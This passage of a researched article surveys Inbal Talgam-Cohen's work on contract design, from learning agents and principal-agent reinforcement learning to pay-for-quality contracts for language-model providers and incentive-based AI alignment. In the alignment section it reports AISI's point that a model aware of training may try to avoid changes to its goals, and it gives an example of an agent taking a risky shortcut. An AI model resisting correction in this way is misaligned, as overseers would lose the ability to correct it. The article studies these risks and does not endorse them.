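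Saig and colleagues tested how often threshold contracts suffice using a public database of learning curves, which record how accurate a method becomes as its training set grows. The training sets ranged from 16 to 32,768 examples. In more than 85 per cent of cases the cheapest contract was a threshold contract, and insisting on a simple contract generally raised the required budget by less than 1 per cent. On a standard set of handwritten digits, two methods each needed about 23,000 examples to reach 94 per cent accuracy, but one required a far larger budget because the client could less easily distinguish the results of a large dataset from those of smaller ones. Testing the classifier on more cases lowers the budget.

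A client rarely knows the learning curve in advance, but it can train a classifier on a small pilot dataset and extrapolate. In the digits experiment, this was enough to get the firm to use roughly 10 to 30 times as many examples as the pilot contained. Underestimating the curve reduced accuracy only gradually, but even a slight overestimate set the threshold so high that the firm gave up and used the smallest dataset. A client in doubt should therefore set the threshold slightly too low, much as a principal in the earlier work should offer a share slightly too high.

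The case for thresholds depends on the fixed budget. In the same year, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assumed that the client also values unspent money and that learning curves have a particular form. Under these assumptions, they found that linear contracts are approximately optimal.

### Tel Aviv and agents that learn by trial

According to Tel Aviv University, Talgam-Cohen was initially a senior lecturer after her move in 2023. Her CV lists her as an associate professor since 2024. Her research group spans Tel Aviv and the Technion. Her homepage lists an Israel Science Foundation grant for 2024 to 2028, "Contract Design, Machine Learning and Statistical Inference", which combines the same subjects as *Delegated Classification*.

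Unlike the firm in that paper, which can calculate which dataset is most profitable, a new employee often has to learn from experience how much effort pays off. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who deals with such an agent over many rounds and can change the contract along the way. The agent uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best single action would have done. The main results are for "mean-based" algorithms, which keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far and almost always choose an action whose total is the highest or close to it.

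Their example can be stated with a success worth 12 to the principal. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs 2 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 6 and always succeeds. If the contract never changes, the principal does best by paying either 4 or 8 for each success, and keeps an average of 4 per round either way.

Suppose there are 100 rounds, and the principal pays slightly more than 8 per success for the first 50 and nothing after that. In the first half, the agent makes a full effort and the principal keeps almost 4 per round. By round 50, moderate and full effort each have a running total of about 100. Once payment stops, the total for full effort falls by 6 per round, while the total for moderate effort falls by only 2 and stays above zero until the end. The agent therefore switches to moderate effort and continues without pay, which earns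 the principal 6 per round. Overall, the principal averages 5 per round instead of 4, and the agent ends up with almost nothing.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because the agent drops through its actions, starting with the most costly. They prove that if outcomes are either success or failure, or if the principal uses only linear contracts, some free-fall contract is the best strategy against a mean-based agent, and a computer can find it quickly. Under linear contracts, such an agent responds to the average share offered so far. In the example, that average starts at two thirds and ends at one third, the lowest share at which moderate effort is still worthwhile. To prove the result for linear contracts, they rewrite any sequence of them step by step, without reducing the principal's earnings, until the agent's effort never rises.

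In some settings, both the principal and the agent earn far more under a changing contract than under the best unchanging one, because the changing contract leads to more valuable work overall. In auctions, by contrast, earlier research had shown that a seller can take the entire surplus from a mean-based bidder. An agent can also protect itself by using a more careful algorithm, which checks for each action whether a different one would have been better in the rounds when the agent used it. The principal gains nothing by changing the contract against such an agent.

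Free-fall contracts also require the principal to know when the relationship will end. If it could end at any time within some range, the guaranteed advantage over an unchanging contract shrinks towards zero as the range widens. This limits the result's relevance to ordinary employment, where few people know far in advance when they will leave. Guruganesh and colleagues also found that free-fall contracts need not be optimal once the principal can change the relative payments for different outcomes as well as their overall level.

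Other researchers have since studied principals who also have to learn. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) gives a principal an algorithm for learning contracts that still work when the agent's choice is only approximately the best one. If the agent's deviations are small enough, the principal's average loss compared with the best contract approaches zero over time.

### Contracts for tasks with many steps

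The rounds in a free-fall contract are identical, but in many tasks each action changes what the agent can do next. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ivanov, Dütting, Talgam-Cohen, Tonghan Wang and David Parkes combined contracts with reinforcement learning, in which software learns a course of action from the rewards it receives. They proposed paying AI agents to cooperate. A common alternative is to alter the agents' rewards during training, but this ignores what the changes would cost and assumes that one designer controls the training of every agent, which is unrealistic if different companies run them.

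At each step, the principal sees the current situation and offers a payment for each possible outcome. The agent then takes a hidden action, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next situation. Ivanov and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other starting from any situation. This rules out empty threats. For example, the principal can't credibly threaten to withhold pay tomorrow if the agent fails today, because tomorrow it will still want work done and will have to pay for it.

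Their algorithm alternates between computing the agent's best response to the principal's current contracts and computing the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds. The first pass settles the last step of the task, since nothing comes after it, and each later pass settles the step before. A task with T steps therefore needs at most T + 1 passes.

This guarantee assumes full knowledge of the task. When the principal must learn the task by trial, a neural network estimates which action to recommend in each situation, and a linear program calculates the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it. As with simpler contracts, paying slightly too little can be costly, but Ivanov and colleagues prove that small extra payments, which they call nudging, can limit the loss. On randomly generated decision trees, the principal earned within 1 to 2 per cent of the optimum using the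 learned contracts without nudging, even against an agent that always responded optimally. The principal recommended the best action in only about 90 per cent of situations, so most of its mistakes probably had little effect on its earnings.

A harder test was the Coin Game, a standard problem in which two players, red and blue, collect coins on a grid. This version used a 7 by 7 grid and lasted 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Total earnings are highest if both leave the other's coins alone, but selfish players take any coin they can reach. Ivanov and colleagues added a principal that aimed to maximise the players' combined earnings while paying as little as possible. It learned contracts that achieved the same total as fully cooperative players, with payments of just over 30 per cent of that total.

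They then trained new players from scratch under these contracts. The new players followed the principal's recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of situations, and total earnings stayed close to the optimum. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to payments designed to make following the recommendation worthwhile whatever the other player does. Paying out a fixed share of total earnings, with the same overall budget, worked much less well because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

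The Coin Game tests cooperation rather than moral hazard, since the principal in this version sees what both players do. The game was also too complex for the contracts to be checked against players that respond perfectly. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to perform well. Talgam-Cohen still lists the paper as a working paper. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) takes a related approach to groups with different types of agents. The principal learns linear contracts, which the agents can refuse.

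## Contracts for language models, AI alignment and public policy, 2024 to 2026

A firm that trains a classifier for a client can save money by collecting less data, and a firm that sells text from a language model can do so by using a cheaper model. Customers usually pay per token (a word or piece of a word), at a rate that depends on the model they choose. The provider runs the models on its own computers, so it can answer some requests with a cheaper model and still charge for the best one. A weak answer does not prove that the provider switched models, because good models also produce weak answers at times.

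In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) propose that customers of language models pay for the quality of each answer instead of its length. Their example of a customer is a healthcare company that wants the most advanced model to summarise its medical notes. An automatic evaluator, such as a set of software tests or another language model, would score the answers.

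### Paying for quality when costs are unknown

In their setting, the client knows from past data how often each of the provider's models earns each score, but all it knows about running costs is that the best model costs at most b more than the cheapest. The paper extends the link between contracts and statistical tests in *Delegated Classification* from two actions with known costs to any number of models with unknown costs.

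A contract is cost-robust if the provider prefers the best model whatever the true costs are within that bound. In the worst case, every other model costs as little as the cheapest one, so the provider must earn at least b more on average by using the best model than by using any other. Only the probabilities of the scores then matter, and the problem becomes statistical testing.

Let B be the maximum payment, so that the contract pays some fraction of B for each score. A test that guesses from the score whether the best model wrote the answer works with the same fractions. Let TP be the probability that the test recognises the best model (true positives), and FN = 1 − TP the probability that it fails to (false negatives). Let FP be the probability that it mistakes another model for the best one (false positives), taking the model for which this happens most often. The provider earns B ×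 TP on average with the best model and at most B × FP with any other, so the client needs B(TP − FP) to be at least b. This gives

smallest maximum payment = b / (1 − R), where R = FP + FN

smallest expected payment = b / (1 − r), where r = FP / TP

Each formula uses the test that makes R or r as small as possible.

Suppose the good model passes a test 60 per cent of the time, the cheap one passes 40 per cent of the time, and the extra cost of the good model is 1. Then R is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and r is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. For the provider to be willing to use the good model, the client must pay 5 per pass, or 3 on average. Of that 3, 1 covers the extra cost, and the client has to pay the other 2 because the provider would earn that much on average by using the cheap model.

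With more than two scores, the two formulas can lead to different contracts. Suppose the cheap model's answers are poor, fair or excellent with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the good model's with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The lowest possible maximum payment is 2.5, which the client pays for any answer better than poor, at an average cost of 2.25. Paying 5 only for excellent answers lowers the average to 1.5, but the provider is then paid nothing for 70 per cent of its answers. Saig and colleagues note that such a contract may put off providers who dislike risk.

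A client who doesn't know the models' costs can have to pay more. Suppose three models pass 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time and cost 0, 0.5 and 1. A client who knows these costs can secure the best model for 2.5 per pass, but one who knows only the bound of 1 has to pay 5, because the middle model might cost nothing. Saig and colleagues prove that the maximum payment rises by at most a factor of b/a, where b is the bound and a is the smallest cost difference between the best model and any other. In this example the payment rises by the full factor, which is 2.

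The experiments used Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, now several generations old, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Saig and colleagues estimated the running costs from electricity use. On two sets of programming problems, uncertainty about costs raised the necessary payment by about 15 per cent. Payments had to be higher on the easier set, because the largest model's lead over the others was smaller there.

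For conversation, they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts with follow-up questions. GPT-4 had scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. They looked for the best contracts among those that never pay less for a higher score. The results below are in dollars per million tokens.

| Client's aim | Costs known | Costs uncertain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payment | 4.19 | 4.82 | 15% |
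| Lowest maximum payment | 6.16 | 6.63 | 7.6% |

The paper gives the second increase as 1.7 per cent, which does not match its dollar figures. The increases are modest partly because the client in these calculations knew the range of the smaller models' costs. The contract with the lowest maximum pays nothing for the lowest score, a bonus for the highest and a base rate for everything between.

### Paying for a second check

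In the 60/40 example, the client pays 3 for something that costs 1, because the test doesn't reliably show which model the provider used. Human reviewers would be more reliable, but they also cost money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, including Talgam-Cohen and Ariel Procaccia, study contracts in which the result of a cheap check determines whether to pay for a costly one. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

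Suppose an expert can tell, for a fee of 0.5, which model wrote an answer. If the client has every answer inspected, it pays the provider 1 and the expert 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If it sends the expert only answers that pass the free test, it can pay the provider 1.67 for each one the expert confirms. The provider still gets 1 on average, but the expert's fees average 0.3, so the total falls to 1.3. Inspecting only answers that fail the test is cheaper, because the good model fails less often than it passes. The client then pays the provider 2.5 for each confirmed answer, and its total cost averages 1.2.

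Inspection can leave the client with no profit. In one of the paper's examples, the good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, while the cheap model is free and worthless. The free check reveals nothing, and an inspection costs 1. The good model creates a surplus of 1, but the client would spend the entire 2 on inspection and payment to the provider. In the standard contract model, which has no inspections, a linear contract always lets the principal keep part of the surplus.

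Finding the best adaptive contract means deciding which results of the cheap check should trigger an inspection, and each additional possible result doubles the number of combinations. For any given combination, a computer can quickly find the best payments. Saig and colleagues prove that it can also quickly find the best combination if the number of models is small and fixed, because some optimal contract then requires inspection after only a few results. It can also do this quickly if the number of possible evaluation results is small and fixed.

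The best contract can also be found quickly if the client wants the most expensive model and the two checks are independent, as two separate batches of software tests might be. That contract needs to pay for only one combination of results. These guarantees assume that a higher score is always stronger evidence of a costlier model. Without that assumption, finding the best contract can be NP-hard even when the checks are independent.

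In general, approximating the client's best payoff within any constant factor is NP-hard. The proof uses a network in which each point represents a result of the cheap check, and each line represents a way of cutting corners that an inspection at either end can expose. The client has to inspect at least one end of every line while leaving as many points as possible uninspected. This amounts to finding the largest set of points with no lines between them, a classic problem that is hard even to approximate.

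In theory, the client can always save money by having fewer answers inspected at random and paying more for each confirmed one, so no contract is optimal. If the expert inspects one answer in ten and the client pays 10 for each confirmed answer, the provider still earns 1 on average and the expert's fees fall to 0.05. Inspecting one in a hundred and paying 100 is cheaper still. Saig and colleagues consider two realistic restrictions, either of which ensures that an optimal contract exists. The client may be unable to commit to a probability of inspection, or the payment after an inspection may never exceed the payment without one. Under the second restriction, inspecting one answer in ten would mean paying 10 for every answer, so rare inspections no longer save money.

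The paper includes two calculations on benchmark data. The first uses AlpacaEval, in which evaluators compare models' answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could choose between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the costly one was a human comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answer. Under the best contract, the client pays $0.03 for a long answer without a human comparison, and $0.47 for a short answer if the human prefers it. This contract leads the provider to use GPT-4o and leaves the client $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than the best non-adaptive contract. That gain depends on the assumption that an answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's is worth $2 to the client.

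The second calculation uses six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, and 500 software bugs from SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix them. The client runs two tests, then uses the results to decide whether to run eight more. When tests are cheap, it should run the extra eight after two passes. As tests become more expensive, it should run them only after two failures, and eventually not at all. Saig and colleagues assume here that the client always wants the best model. Neither calculation shows how a real provider would respond to such a contract, and a client would need enough bargaining power to get one.

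### Hidden choices beyond the model

Both papers treat the choice of model as the provider's only hidden action. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add a second one, the number of tokens the model may use to work out an answer. They assume that a model's accuracy after x useful tokens is

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k determines how quickly it gets there. If each token costs the provider c and the client pays it a share α of the value of the accuracy, the provider's best budget is (1/k) ln(αMk/c), or zero if that is negative. A larger share therefore buys more tokens as well as a better model.

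Sreenivas and Larson fitted such curves to several small open models. On a set of mathematics problems, at the token prices they assumed, a provider should switch from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one when its share reaches about 0.37. Their fitted values imply that accuracy then jumps from about 47 to 70 per cent. Raising the share to 0.8 would increase accuracy to about 77 per cent, because the provider would let the larger model use about 165 more tokens. The client does best by offering just enough for the provider to switch. The choice of model matters most in this case, but a client who gets the right model can still get less work from it than it could do.

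The statistical contracts could in principle treat every combination of model and token budget as a separate action. However, a client who knows only the bound b must allow for the possibility that cutting the budget by 1 per cent saves the provider the whole of b. Such a small cut would barely change the scores, so R would be close to 1 and the payment b/(1 − R) would be very large. To deter such cuts at a reasonable price, the client needs to know more about costs. Sreenivas and Larson assume that it does, because their provider uses publicly available models.

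Providers might also adapt to the evaluator. Under the AlpacaEval contract, for instance, a provider could collect $0.03 per answer without any inspection by instructing a cheap model to write long answers. The calculation does not include that option.

### From the company to the model

In these papers the agent is a company that wants money. In AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, the agent may be the model. Talgam-Cohen has been involved in alignment since at least 2024, when she took part in a workshop with Katrina Ligett, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University. In 2026 she received a grant for "Mitigating Moral Hazard in AI Using Contracts" from the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

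According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications, and the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The announcement describes only three of the 60 projects. Hers is not one of the three, but her homepage and CV both list the grant. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

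In July 2026, Talgam-Cohen, Nicole Immorlica, Eden Saig and Alex Smolin held a workshop on incentive-based AI alignment at the EC conference. They defined alignment broadly, as the correspondence between AI behaviour and human goals, and invited work on subjects from moral hazard and pricing to collusion between algorithms. Smolin, an economist in Toulouse, had also won an Alignment Project grant with Piotr Dworczak (Toulouse School of Economics, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026).

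Economists had considered the model as an agent before. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracts* proposed using research on contracts that cannot cover every eventuality to understand alignment. Some of the mathematics in Talgam-Cohen's papers also applies directly to models. If an agent's harmful and harmless behaviour lead to the same scores, TP equals FP and no payment based on those scores can favour the harmless behaviour, whether the agent is a company or a model.

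Payment is harder to apply to language models, which have no inherent use for money. The players in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* responded to payments because their training treated payments as reward. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda for the Alignment Project, suggests that the different environments in which developers could train a model might serve as contracts. Unlike a contract, which takes the agent's preferences as given, training can also change what the model pursues. AISI points out that a model that knows it is in training may try to avoid such changes.

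Severe harm is another obstacle. Gabriel Carroll's result in favour of linear contracts assumes that the agent cannot do the principal great damage, an assumption AISI does not want to make about AI. In the earlier project, worth 10, the agent gets a quarter of the reward and succeeds with probability 0.6. A shortcut might raise this to 0.7 at no extra cost but carry a 1 per cent chance of causing damage of 1,000. The agent's average pay would rise from 1.5 to 1.75, while the damage would cost the principal 10 on average. Under limited liability the agent would bear none of that loss, so it would take the shortcut. AISI lists finding better mechanisms for such cases as an open problem.

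### Consumers, democracy and public positions

Talgam-Cohen also returned to law in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (2023), written with the legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein. They argue that algorithms can make markets more efficient but can also exploit customers who lack information or make predictable mistakes. For example, a customer who believes a product worth 50 is worth 80 loses 10 if the seller charges everyone 60. A seller whose algorithm detects the mistake can charge that customer 80, which raises the loss to 30. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen call for better disclosure and more transparency about algorithms, and want regulators to police how algorithms are designed in some cases.

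Talgam-Cohen leads the technology programme of Tel Aviv University's Center for Applied Research on Risks to Democracy, which she joined recently, according to her homepage. She also co-organised SIGecom's 2026 winter meeting and serves on the steering committee of a workshop series on computer science and law.

In autumn 2025 she became a senior fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which the company describes as its think tank for an inclusive and trustworthy AI economy. The fellowship helped fund the work on adaptive contracts, although Microsoft sells access to language models. Talgam-Cohen and Immorlica, who works at Yale and Microsoft Research, have also written a chapter on contracts for AI.

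Her documented public statements are mostly about incentives. In Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Inbal Talgam-Cohen*, she expresses interest in how algorithms could improve incentives in healthcare, for example through pay for performance. The Israeli news site Ynet featured her lab in December 2025. She does not appear to have said publicly how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is, when she expects AI to match human abilities, or how governments should regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. Her joint call with Bar-Gill and Sunstein for regulators to police algorithms concerns consumer markets.
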